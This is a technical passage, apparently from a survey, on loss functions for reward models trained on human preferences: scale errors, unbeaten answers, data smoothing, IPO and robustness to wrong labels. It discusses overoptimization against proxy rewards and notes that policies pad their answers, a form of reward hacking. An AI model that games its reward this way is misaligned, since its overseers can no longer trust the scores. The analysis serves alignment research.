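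Pukdee and colleagues also connect the Bradley–Terry model to how developers build a dataset. If the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources, the model holds automatically, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the winning source to its probability under the losing source. The answers are not independent if someone edits the rejected answer to make the preferred one, so the model may not hold for datasets built that way.

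### Proper losses

The squared and Savage losses penalize predicted probabilities in the same way, up to a constant factor, but they recover different rewards because they convert probabilities to rewards differently. If q is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, the Savage loss equals (1 − q)² with q = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the squared loss equals 4(1 − q)² with q = (1 + z)/2.

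*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) describes margin losses in general as a loss on probabilities combined with a link function, which converts the probability into a margin. The loss on probabilities is proper if predicting the true probability p minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) notes that the hinge loss cannot be split this way. The margin that minimizes its expected loss is 1 for both p = 0.6 and p = 0.99, so no function could turn the margin back into a probability.

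For a differentiable proper loss, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the predicted probability q is (q − p)·w(q), where p is the true preference probability and the weight w(q) determines how heavily the loss penalizes errors near q.

| Margin loss | Penalty in terms of q | Link from q to z | Weight at q = 0.99 relative to q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log q | log(q/(1 − q)) | 25 |
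| Exponential | √((1 − q)/q) | ½·log(q/(1 − q)) | 127 |
| Squared | 4(1 − q)² | 2q − 1 | 1 |
| Savage | (1 − q)² | log(q/(1 − q)) | 1 |

Gans (2026) points out in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* that many losses for two-way choices are strictly proper, and that which one is best can depend on what makes learning difficult. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *DPO Unchained* that developers using DPO-style methods can combine any valid pair of reward and loss functions with any model of human choice from a broad class, so choosing a different loss does not commit them to a particular theory of how people choose. They also prove that the loss need not be convex.

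The logarithmic loss, −log q, penalizes a probability error of a given size more heavily when the true probability is near 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.99 and the model predicts 0.9999, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions, 0.036 nats. An equally large error at a true probability of 0.5 adds about 0.0002 nats, roughly 180 times less.

Predicting a preference probability of 0.9999 when the true value is 0.99 overestimates the reward margin by 4.6 units but adds only 0.036 nats to the expected logistic loss. The same overestimate adds 1.62 nats, about 45 times more, when the true margin is zero. The logistic loss is therefore sensitive to probability errors near 0 and 1 but relatively insensitive to reward errors when the true margin is large.

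### The cost of a reward error at different margins

For the logistic loss, the excess cost of predicting the margin z when the true margin is m is

log(1 + exp(z)) − log(1 + exp(m)) − p·(z − m), with p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)).

Overestimating the margin by one unit raises the loss by 0.120 nats when the true margin is 0 and by 0.0025 nats when it is 5, a factor of 49. At a true margin of 10, the increase is 0.00002 nats. Underestimating by one unit at a true margin of 5 raises the loss by 0.0047 nats, so the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Even predicting a margin of 10 when the true margin is 5 raises the loss by only 0.027 nats.

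The penalty for a reward error falls at the extremes because a unit of reward changes the predicted probability q by only about q(1 − q), which is tiny there. This factor cancels the large weight that the logarithmic penalty puts on extreme probabilities, so the slope of the loss with respect to the margin is q − p, where p is the true probability. For an overestimate, the slope can't exceed 1 − p, which is 0.0067 at a true margin of 5.

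The next table compares loss functions at the same two preference probabilities, p = 0.5 and p = 0.9933 (log-odds of 5). Each entry is the excess loss from overestimating the function's own target margin by one unit.

| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9933 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.120 | 0.0025 | 49 |
| Exponential | 0.543 | 0.089 | 6 |
| Squared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Savage | 0.053 | 0.00002 | 3,000 |

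The squared loss penalizes an error of a given size equally at every margin, but it measures errors on a scale that compresses the largest differences. The Savage loss penalizes errors at the extremes far less than the logistic loss does, although both recover the same log-odds.

The optimizer gives no such discount for extreme margins. Under the KL penalty, overrating an answer by one unit multiplies its odds by exp(1/beta), wherever the error arose. If the policy depended on predicted preference probabilities instead, the step from 0.9933 to 0.9975 would hardly matter. (A developer can convert scores back into probabilities after training, which is one way to exploit this.)

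Pukdee and colleagues state as a lemma that a pair of answers keeps its order as long as the error in its margin is smaller than the true margin. Exaggerating a large margin doesn't change which answer wins, but it can distort the margins of other pairs. Suppose A and A′ are equally good, and annotators have compared each of them only with a poor answer, C, that is 5 units worse. If training overrates A by one unit, the loss on the pair A and C rises by only 0.0025. But the policy's odds of producing A rather than A′ rise by a factor of exp(1/beta), even though they are equally good. The same error would have raised the loss by 0.120 if annotators had compared A with A′ directly.

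Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data. Their bound on the error of a learned reward difference contains 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 150 at p = 0.9933. They infer that annotators should compare answers of similar quality. Elsewhere in the paper, they favor comparing answers to different prompts, because the quality gaps are then larger on average and annotators make fewer mistakes. Larger gaps make it easier for a model to learn which answer is better but harder to learn by how much. In their example with normally distributed quality, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly at one level of spread and 84% when the variance is ten times as large.

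### Whether the correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that optimization often needs only the order of the answers, in which case the reward scale doesn't matter. They call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two answers as the true reward does, which makes its scores an increasing function of the true reward. They write that this is enough for optimization by sampling and for contextual bandits, in which a system repeatedly picks one option for a given situation. Best-of-n is the clearest case, since it uses only the order.

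On this view, the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. This discards the pairing, and the reward reflects how often an answer wins against random opponents. They compared this approach with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, and present it as an effective and more flexible alternative.

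The guarantee that a model which agrees with annotators also agrees with the true reward holds only under strict conditions. With one setting of its constants, guaranteeing the correct order on 70% of pairs requires the model to match annotators on 99.5% of pairs. The annotators must also be right at least 97% of the time on practically every pair. By comparison, the reward models in *Llama 2* matched annotators on about 63% of pairs.

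Preserving the true order of rewards also helps when the policy is KL-penalized. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about wrong labels, but it also proves that the optimal policy for any order-preserving reward has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. This holds if the reference policy gives every answer some probability and at least two answers differ in true reward.

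The policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by W = exp(r/beta)/Z. The gain in expected true reward equals the covariance between the true reward and W under the reference policy. Better answers have higher scores r and so higher W, which makes the covariance positive.

The same reasoning also shows that exactly optimizing a reward that ranks answers correctly can't produce overoptimization, however badly the reward distorts the scale. As beta shrinks, the expected true reward changes at a rate proportional to the covariance between the true reward and the score under the current policy, and this covariance is never negative if the score ranks answers correctly. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured under best-of-n must therefore have involved answers that the proxy ranked wrongly.

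A three-answer example tests both claims. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy chooses each a third of the time, so its expected true reward is 0.83. The table gives the expected true reward after optimizing against each of five sets of scores.

| Scores of A, B, C | Order | KL-penalized policy, beta = 1 | Best-of-n, very large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, 0 | correct | 1.55 | 2 |
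| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | correct | 0.90 | 2 |
| 5.1, 5, 0 | correct | 1.28 | 2 |
| 1, 1.1, 0 | A and B reversed | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| 1, 5, 0 | A and B reversed | 0.52 | 0.5 |

Every correctly ordered set of scores beats the reference policy, as the theorem implies, and best-of-n gives the same result for all of them. Under the KL penalty, however, the improvement ranges from 0.07 to 0.72. Part of this variation comes from the choice of beta. For the scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0, lowering beta to 0.1 raises the result from 0.90 to 1.45. For 5.1, 5 and 0, A scores barely higher than B, and a moderate beta can't correct that.

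When the top two answers are in the wrong order, the scale determines whether optimization helps or hurts. Both reversed sets of scores rank two of the three pairs correctly, so an accuracy test would give them the same score. With a small error, the policy improves on the reference at beta = 1 because it still moves away from C. The result drops to 0.90 at beta = 0.1 and 0.68 at beta = 0.05, the familiar pattern of overoptimization. With a large error, the policy is already worse than the reference at beta = 1. Since real reward models always make some ranking mistakes, the case for ignoring scale is much weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

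Scale also affects how quickly the policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the scores of the initial policy's answers vary little, the objective is nearly flat and policy-gradient training raises the true reward slowly. A more accurate reward model can therefore raise the true reward more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores are more spread out.

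In a second theorem, Nishimori and colleagues show that training produces the correct order with every loss that gives a single pair's margin the correct sign, including the logistic, squared, hinge and sigmoid losses. The theorem assumes that a majority of annotators prefers the answer with the higher true reward on every pair, and that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data.

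These assumptions are not quite sufficient. The proof applies a result about classifiers that can choose each pair's margin freely, but the reward margin between answers 1 and 3 must equal the margin between 1 and 2 plus the margin between 2 and 3. Suppose answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability 0.51 and answer 3 with probability 0.60, while answer 2 beats answer 3 with probability 0.99. The majority order is 1, 2, 3. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, both the logistic and the squared loss put answer 2 first, because it wins the most comparisons in total. In the four-answer example above, the squared loss fails even under the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem holds when one set of scores minimizes the loss on every pair, as is the case for the logistic loss under the Bradley–Terry model.

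The assumptions are also strong. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a perfectly trained model will rank the wrong one higher. The coverage assumption is far from true for language models, whose possible answers vastly outnumber the comparisons in any dataset. Sun and colleagues note that a typical answer in a preference dataset appears in exactly one comparison. The order of almost every other pair depends on how the network generalizes.

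## Unbeaten and rarely compared answers

If an answer wins 9 of its 10 comparisons with another, the logistic loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2. If it wins all 10, the log-odds are infinite and no finite margin minimizes the loss. Unbeaten records are common when there are few comparisons. An answer with a true margin of 2 wins each comparison with probability 0.88, so it wins five in a row 53% of the time.

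### When no finite scores fit best

L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist if and only if there is no way to split the answers into two groups such that the first group won every comparison between the groups. Butler and Whelan (2000) restate his condition in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

Such a split rules out a finite minimum. Adding a positive constant c to every score in the winning group leaves the margins within each group unchanged but raises every margin between the groups by c, so the logistic loss falls. A larger c always lowers it further. The simplest case is a single unbeaten answer, but the score of an answer with some losses can diverge too. If two answers each sometimes beat the other but never lose to anything else, their scores go to infinity together.

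Butler and Whelan turn the condition into a procedure. They draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If a path of arrows leads from answer i to answer j and another leads back, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If paths lead only from i to j, the probability is 1. If no path connects them in either direction, any probability fits the data equally well.

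In a typical language-model dataset, most answers appear in only one comparison, so most pairs have no answers in common. If training could set every answer's score freely, each recorded pair would get an infinite margin and all other pairs an arbitrary one. Real reward models avoid this because they score all answers with the same parameters. For a model that computes scores as a weighted sum of features, no finite weights minimize the loss if some set of weights gives no recorded pair a negative margin and at least one pair a positive margin. Suppose the two answers differ in some formatting feature in only three pairs, and the preferred answer has the feature each time. The weight on that feature then has no finite optimum, however much annotators disagree about everything else.

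### How fast the scores grow

When the optimum is infinite, training moves toward it but never reaches it. If a margin starts at zero and moves freely under n unanimous comparisons, it is roughly log(n·t) after training time t. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies the general case of a linear model on separable data. The weight vector grows without limit, but its direction converges very slowly to the maximum-margin separator, the direction that makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible for a given vector length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes late training as increasing the vector's length while slowly rotating its direction.

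The direction determines how the model ranks answers, and the length determines how far apart it scores them. Best-of-n therefore depends only on the direction. Under a KL penalty, a growing length acts like a shrinking beta, so long training weakens the penalty even if beta stays fixed. The distinction also explains why continued training can be worthwhile even while the validation loss rises, as Soudry and colleagues observed. The ranking may still be improving while the growing length increases the loss on the remaining mistakes.

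The maximum-margin direction takes no account of how often a feature appears. Suppose feature A separates the answers in 1,000 pairs and feature B in a single pair, by the same amount, and the answer with the feature always wins. The maximum-margin direction weights A and B equally. Gradient descent on the total logistic loss gets there slowly:

| Training time | Weight on A | Weight on B | Ratio |
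|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.44 | 16 |
| 152 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 22,000 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

A developer who stops early gets a model that discounts the evidence from one pair, and longer training gradually removes the discount.

The loss function affects the final direction through its tail. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses whose tails shrink faster than any polynomial, including the logistic and exponential losses. Gradient descent does not reach that direction when the tails are heavier. Swapping the logistic loss for the exponential loss therefore doesn't change the ranking that a linear model eventually learns from separable data, although it changes how quickly the model learns it.

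### A thousand comparisons and one

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a bandit problem with three options, called arms, to argue that rarely compared answers cause overoptimization. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so arm 1 beats either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

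The thousand comparisons estimate the margin between arms 1 and 2 to within about 0.07 of its true value. Arm 1 wins the single comparison with probability 0.73, and the logistic loss then pushes arm 3's score to minus infinity. That estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't harm a policy that picks the best arm. If arm 3 wins instead, which happens with probability 0.27, its score goes to plus infinity and the policy picks a worthless arm. No KL penalty can prevent this, because the penalty divides the reward by beta, and infinity divided by any beta is still infinite.

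The formal version of the example holds for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons. In a dataset of n comparisons, each has a 1/n chance of involving arm 3, so the expected number of such comparisons is always one. Zhu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large and the policy loses the whole reward of 1. This probability is roughly the chance of exactly one comparison involving arm 3 (0.37) times the chance that arm 3 wins it (0.27). If the chance of comparing arm 3 stayed fixed as n grew, the problem would disappear with more data.

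With more rarely compared arms, at least one becomes almost certain to win by luck. If ten worthless arms each faced arm 1 once, at least one would win with probability 0.96, and optimization would select it.

A loss that stops at a finite margin limits the damage from a wrong ranking but doesn't correct the ranking. After a win for arm 3, the squared loss places arm 3 1 point above arm 1, and arm 1 about 0.46 above arm 2. With beta = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the optimized policy picks arm 3 with probability 0.63, and optimization lowers the policy's expected true reward from 0.33 to 0.23.

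### Labels that soften during training

Pessimism, one remedy from bandit theory, subtracts more from the score of an arm with fewer comparisons. Its guarantees assume bounded scores. It fails in this example because an infinite score minus a finite correction is still infinite.

Stopping early works better. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, the differences between answers' scores are proportional to the differences in their net wins (wins minus losses). If arm 1 beats arm 2 in 731 of the thousand comparisons and loses once to arm 3, it has 461 net wins. Arm 2 has −462 and arm 3 has +1, so arm 1 is far ahead. This may explain why developers train reward models for only one or two passes. The drawback is that an answer can score higher because it was compared more often. An answer that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, while one that wins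 all ten of its comparisons has only 10.

Iterative data smoothing (IDS), the method Zhu and colleagues propose, lets training continue by changing the labels along the way. It begins with the usual labels, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and repeats two steps in each pass:

1. Update the reward model on the current labels, using the logistic loss and a learning rate α.
2. Move each label a fraction η of the way toward the probability that the updated model predicts for it.

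For a frequently compared pair, the scores change much faster than the labels, so their predicted win rate settles near the observed one before the labels have changed much. For a rarely compared pair, the label drifts from 1 toward the model's initial prediction of one half before the scores have moved far, and the loss then does little to push them apart.

The method is closely related to an ordinary penalty on large scores. In each step, a score moves in proportion to label minus prediction, and the label moves in proportion to prediction minus label. The total change in a score is thus proportional to the total change in the labels of its comparisons. If training sets every score freely, starts from zero and takes small steps, IDS follows the same path as gradient descent on

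total logistic loss + λ · (sum of squared scores), with λ = n·η/(2α).

The table gives the scores this produces in the three-armed example when arm 3 wins its only comparison.

| λ | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.67 | −1.67 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.63 | 0.26 |

A weak penalty makes arm 3's score finite, but it is still the highest. Above about λ = 0.75, arm 1 scores highest, because a thousand comparisons can keep the scores of arms 1 and 2 a point apart despite the penalty, while a single comparison can't raise arm 3's score very much. But the penalty has the same effect whether arm 3 won through luck or quality, so if arm 3 really were the best, it would still rank below arm 1 at the same value of λ.

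Zhu and colleagues' theorem describes a different endpoint, where all rewards are equal and every label is one half. If so, a developer has to stop before the method erases everything it has learned. But their equations track one label per pair and use one minus that label for comparisons with the opposite outcome, whereas the printed algorithm moves each label separately toward the model's prediction. Even in their equations, other endpoints are possible when all the comparisons of a pair agree, which is the case the method is meant for.

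In the bandit experiments, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, the ordinary logistic loss and its pessimistic version overfitted and led to overoptimization, while IDS reached the best available reward. Zhu and colleagues ran only one random seed, since the results depend heavily on which comparisons occur.

They also trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward, and its scores determined the probability of each label. The test loss began to rise after one or two passes through the data with the logistic loss, but kept falling until it levelled off with IDS. They then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward declined within a few thousand steps under the logistic reward model but kept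 growing under the IDS one.

These runs used η = 0.7, so an original label's weight fell to 0.3 after one update and 0.09 after two. The model was soon training mostly on its own predictions, which made the method work much like gradual early stopping. Zhu and colleagues also restored the best checkpoint at the end of each pass. They attribute overoptimization to the variance of preference data but acknowledge that bias may contribute. More comparisons would reduce the variance but not the bias.

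### Unanimous preferences and the KL penalty

The infinite reward in the three-armed example is an instance of a more general argument by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who developed IPO in response to it. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out their general objective, which is to maximize

expected Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

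where the policy produces y, a fixed distribution produces the opponent y′, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for DPO. The log-odds of a unanimous preference are infinite, so the best policy never produces the losing answer, whatever the value of beta. The KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

IPO leaves the preference probability unchanged, with Ψ(q) = q. As *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) formulates it, the policy then maximizes its chance of beating a sampled opponent, minus a KL penalty weighted by beta. That chance can't exceed 1, so the penalty still affects the policy. If two answers are equally likely under both the reference policy and the opponent distribution, and every annotator prefers the first, IPO with beta = 1 gives the first answer a probability of 62%, compared with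 100% under log-odds.

According to the survey, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in a synthetic bandit experiment, in which DPO tended to overfit and IPO did not. In the earlier three-answer example, the probability of y1 under the squared loss depends on beta. It is 99.9% at beta = 0.1, 56% at beta = 1 and 36% at beta = 10, which is close to the one third it has under the reference policy. Under the logistic loss, the probability approaches 100% at any beta because y1 never loses.

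Tang and colleagues' reply that real annotators are almost never unanimous is a good defense of the logistic loss when data is unlimited. But real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, and a single label is always unanimous. Even with three labels per pair and a true preference probability of 0.8, all three favor the better answer 51% of the time. In practice, then, scores stay finite more because similar pairs with conflicting labels share parameters and training stops early than because annotators disagree on any one pair. If a network is large enough to memorize its training labels, only early stopping keeps its scores finite.

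IPO's bounded objective doesn't guarantee that a policy stays close to its reference either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that models trained on dialogue preferences with DPO or IPO declined significantly on HellaSwag, GSM8K and MATH, which test common sense and mathematics. A model trained with an explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy kept its performance. This is consistent with the DPO and IPO losses acting only on the answers in the dataset.

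### Hidden-state norms in trained reward models

In a neural reward model, scores can grow in two places. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where w is again the weight vector of the final layer, h is the internal representation, or hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. They found that the length of w stays near its initial value of 1 throughout training. The growth occurs in the hidden states: the distance between the preferred and rejected answers' hidden states increases steadily, and so does its spread, with a lengthening tail of very large values. Hong and colleagues propose that excessive variation in the length of h is a major cause of overoptimization. They use that word for a reward model that becomes more accurate on familiar data but not on new prompts or new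 kinds of answer, which is closer to what others call overfitting.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds a penalty to the logistic loss:

λ · (average score of all answers in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues describe BSR as penalizing extreme scores, and they give a gradient proportional to each answer's own score. But differentiating the formula gives a gradient that is the same for every answer and proportional to the batch average. A batch in which all preferred answers score 100 and all rejected ones −100 incurs no penalty, so BSR doesn't cap margins. It restrains the overall level of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined, and to a small extent the differences in level between prompts. Hong and colleagues measured much less variation in hidden-state length with BSR, but their derivation doesn't explain it.

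The experiments used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard and 51,200 training pairs from UltraFeedback, with answers by 17 language models. The team trained reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with four random seeds each. They compared the logistic loss and BSR with the hinge loss and two other alternatives. One divides the margin by √(r_preferred² + r_rejected²), which caps it at √2. The other adds terms to the logistic loss that push preferred scores further up and rejected scores further down.

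The table shows results for two of the smaller models. Accuracy is measured on new answers from the same 17 models to the training prompts. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with the gold model that equals 1 for perfect agreement, is measured on answers from four other models to new prompts.

| Loss | Llama 1B, accuracy | Llama 1B, τ | Qwen 1.5B, accuracy | Qwen 1.5B, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.813 | 0.507 | 0.842 | 0.557 |
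| Hinge | 0.811 | 0.513 | 0.839 | 0.556 |
| Normalized margin | 0.779 | 0.449 | 0.818 | 0.451 |
| Extra push | 0.803 | 0.494 | 0.833 | 0.520 |
| BSR | 0.813 | 0.521 | 0.842 | 0.557 |

The loss that pushes scores apart most strongly does worse than the logistic loss, as the hypothesis predicts. But the loss with the strictest cap on the margin does worst, and the hinge loss, which also stops at a fixed margin, does about as well as the logistic loss. Limiting the margin is evidently not enough to make a reward model generalize. BSR's advantage is small for Llama and negligible for Qwen at this size, though Hong and colleagues report that it is larger in bigger models.

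The effect on policies was tested by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against 3-billion-parameter reward models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The gold score stagnated in the second half of training with the logistic reward model but kept rising with BSR. RLOO compares answers to the same prompt, so shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount has no effect on it. BSR must therefore have helped by changing what the reward model learned, not just by centering its scores.

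Another test used 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models and the Skywork preference data, with Skywork's published model as the logistic baseline. RM-Bench measures accuracy on pairs with subtle differences, sorted by difficulty.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (logistic) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
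| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The stronger penalties raise accuracy on hard pairs but lower it on easy ones, and the overall score hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider this worthwhile because earlier work on RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well the resulting policy performs.

They chose λ = 0.001 and again trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for length, the policy won 9.02% of comparisons, against 8.41% with the logistic reward model and 2.59% before reinforcement learning. The 7% gain in the abstract is the relative difference between the first two figures. The absolute difference is 0.6 points, too small to rule out chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts. The drop in average answer length, from 2,180 to 1,337, is much clearer and suggests that the policy had less to gain from padding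 its answers, a familiar form of reward hacking.

### A variational reward model with a finite optimum

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, change the loss so that even a single unanimous pair has a finite best margin. Their reward model takes N example preferences and an answer as input, and returns a utility u and a confidence s for that answer. For a pair of answers, the utilities give the usual Bradley–Terry probability, μ = σ(u_preferred − u_rejected), and the confidences add up to a concentration κ. Together μ and κ define a Beta distribution over probabilities, which has mean μ and narrows as κ grows, so a higher κ represents a more confident prediction.

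If q is the unknown preference probability, the loss for one pair is

−E[log q] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution).

The first term pushes μ toward 1, as the logistic loss does. The second, a KL term, pulls the reward model's distribution back toward uniform, which represents having no information. This term is unrelated to the KL penalty on a policy.

To find the minimum, write k for N/λ. Up to a constant, the loss equals 1/k times the KL divergence from the model's distribution to one proportional to q^k. The minimum is therefore at that distribution, which has

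μ = (1 + k)/(2 + k) and κ = 2 + k.

The best margin is log(1 + k), which matches the beliefs of someone who started with no information and then saw k wins in a row. With λ = 0.1, the setting in most of the experiments, the best margin is instead 2.4 for one example preference and 5.1 for 16.

The theorem treats μ and κ as free for each pair, so it doesn't describe a network that shares parameters among pairs. A finite optimum also doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimization, as Hong, Tang and Wang conclude. The best μ is always above one half for the recorded winner, so the lucky arm 3 would still rank first.

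The penalty also applies to every record, so its relative weight is the same for one comparison as for a thousand. For λ = 0.1 and N = 1, a single win gives a margin of 2.4, and a win rate of 73% gives 0.81 instead of the true margin of 1, however many comparisons were made. A penalty on squared scores, by contrast, loses influence as comparisons accumulate.

The KL term improved calibration. The team reversed a fraction of the example preferences and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference at the same rate. With 32 examples, the average gap between the two rates was 0.26 for a logistic model trained on the same format, 0.25 for the new loss without its KL term and 0.10 with it. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as the 70.2% that Skywork's logistic model reaches without examples.

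The team also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. It solved 53.8% of the MATH500 benchmark when trained with the new reward model at λ = 0.1, 51.4% with the Skywork model and 50.4% with a program that checks answers. With the new reward model at λ = 0.5, where the penalty is stronger and the optimal margins are smaller, it solved 50.2%. Unlike the Skywork model, the new reward model had also been given eight examples of correct and incorrect reasoning, so its lead can't be attributed to the finite optimum.

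## Wrong labels and losses that limit their influence

*PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in widely used preference datasets are wrong. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, is inconsistent. An unbounded loss can give a small share of these wrong labels a large influence on training.

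### How a few wrong labels can dominate training

Suppose a reward model scores the better answer in a pair 50 points higher, but the annotator chose the worse one. The margin is then −50 and the logistic loss is 50, about the same as the total loss from 72 tied pairs. Training can lower this loss only by shrinking the score difference, and because the model uses the same parameters for every pair, the scores of other pairs change too.

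The table shows the effect in a reward model with two features. For each of three groups of pairs, it lists the better answer's features minus the worse answer's. The last column gives the margins that minimize the logistic loss when 10% of labels are flipped at random, with each margin measured using the correct labels.

| Share of pairs | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
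| 25% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Feature 1 alone would rank every pair correctly, yet the trained model gets half the pairs wrong. Feature 1 would need a weight of 50 to give the last group a margin of 1 by itself. At that weight, each flipped pair in the first group would have a loss of 50. These pairs make up 2.5% of the data, so they would add 1.25 to the average loss, more than twice its minimum of 0.56. Training therefore relies on feature 2, which helps the second group and hurts the third.

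The example follows a 2010 theorem by Long and Servedio. As *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) describes it, a linear model that can classify a dataset perfectly may still do no better than guessing after training on randomly flipped labels. This can happen at any nonzero flip rate and with any loss from a class of convex losses that includes the logistic and the exponential. A model that could set every margin freely would not have this problem, because random flips at a rate below one half leave the majority preference on each pair unchanged.

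### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for every margin z, where K is a constant. Nishimori and colleagues study three examples: the sigmoid loss, the ramp loss max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) and the unhinged loss 1 − z. Differentiating the condition gives ℓ′(z) = ℓ′(−z), so a wrong label on a pair cancels exactly one right label, whatever the margin. Under the logistic loss, at a margin of 5, one wrong label pushes as hard as 148 right ones.

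The robustness proof needs little more than the definition. Suppose each label is flipped with probability ε < 1/2, and let z be the margin under the correct label. The expected loss on the pair is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + εK.

Averaged over all pairs, the noisy loss equals the clean loss times a positive constant, plus another constant, so a reward model with a lower loss than another on clean labels also has a lower expected loss on noisy ones. This holds for any network and does not require knowing ε. In the two-feature example, the sigmoid loss still favors weights that rank every pair correctly.

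For the logistic loss, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) grows roughly like |z|, so randomly flipped labels penalize large margins. This penalty damaged the two-feature model.

A bounded loss need not be symmetric. For the Savage loss, the sum of the losses at a margin and at its negative is 0.5 at a tie and approaches 1 at large margins. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that symmetry is necessary for a strong form of robustness, and that the only convex symmetric losses are straight lines, like the unhinged loss. These losses fall without limit as the margin grows.

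The squared loss is not symmetric, but if the model can rescale its scores, flipping labels at random with probability ε only multiplies the scores that minimize the loss by 1 − 2ε. The ranking is therefore the same as with clean labels, though that ranking may be wrong. In the two-feature example, the squared loss misranks the third group even when every label is correct.

### Noise that favors one side

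Annotators may also err more often in one direction than the other. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. In their noise model, the label is wrong with probability ε_p if the first answer in the pair is better and ε_n if the second is. The first answer is better in a fraction π of pairs.

This case reduces to symmetric noise if the two answers in each pair are swapped with probability one half and the label is reversed whenever they are swapped. A swap changes the sign of both the score difference and the label, so the loss stays the same. After the swaps, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the error rate is π·ε_p + (1 − π)·ε_n whichever answer is better. With π = 0.8, ε_p = 0 and ε_n = 0.5, one-sided noise becomes symmetric noise at a rate of 10%.

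This step equalizes only the average error rate, but the robustness proof requires the same rate on every pair. That requirement is met if the better answer is equally likely to come first in every pair, for instance because the interface shuffles the answers, but not if GPT-4's answer always comes first.

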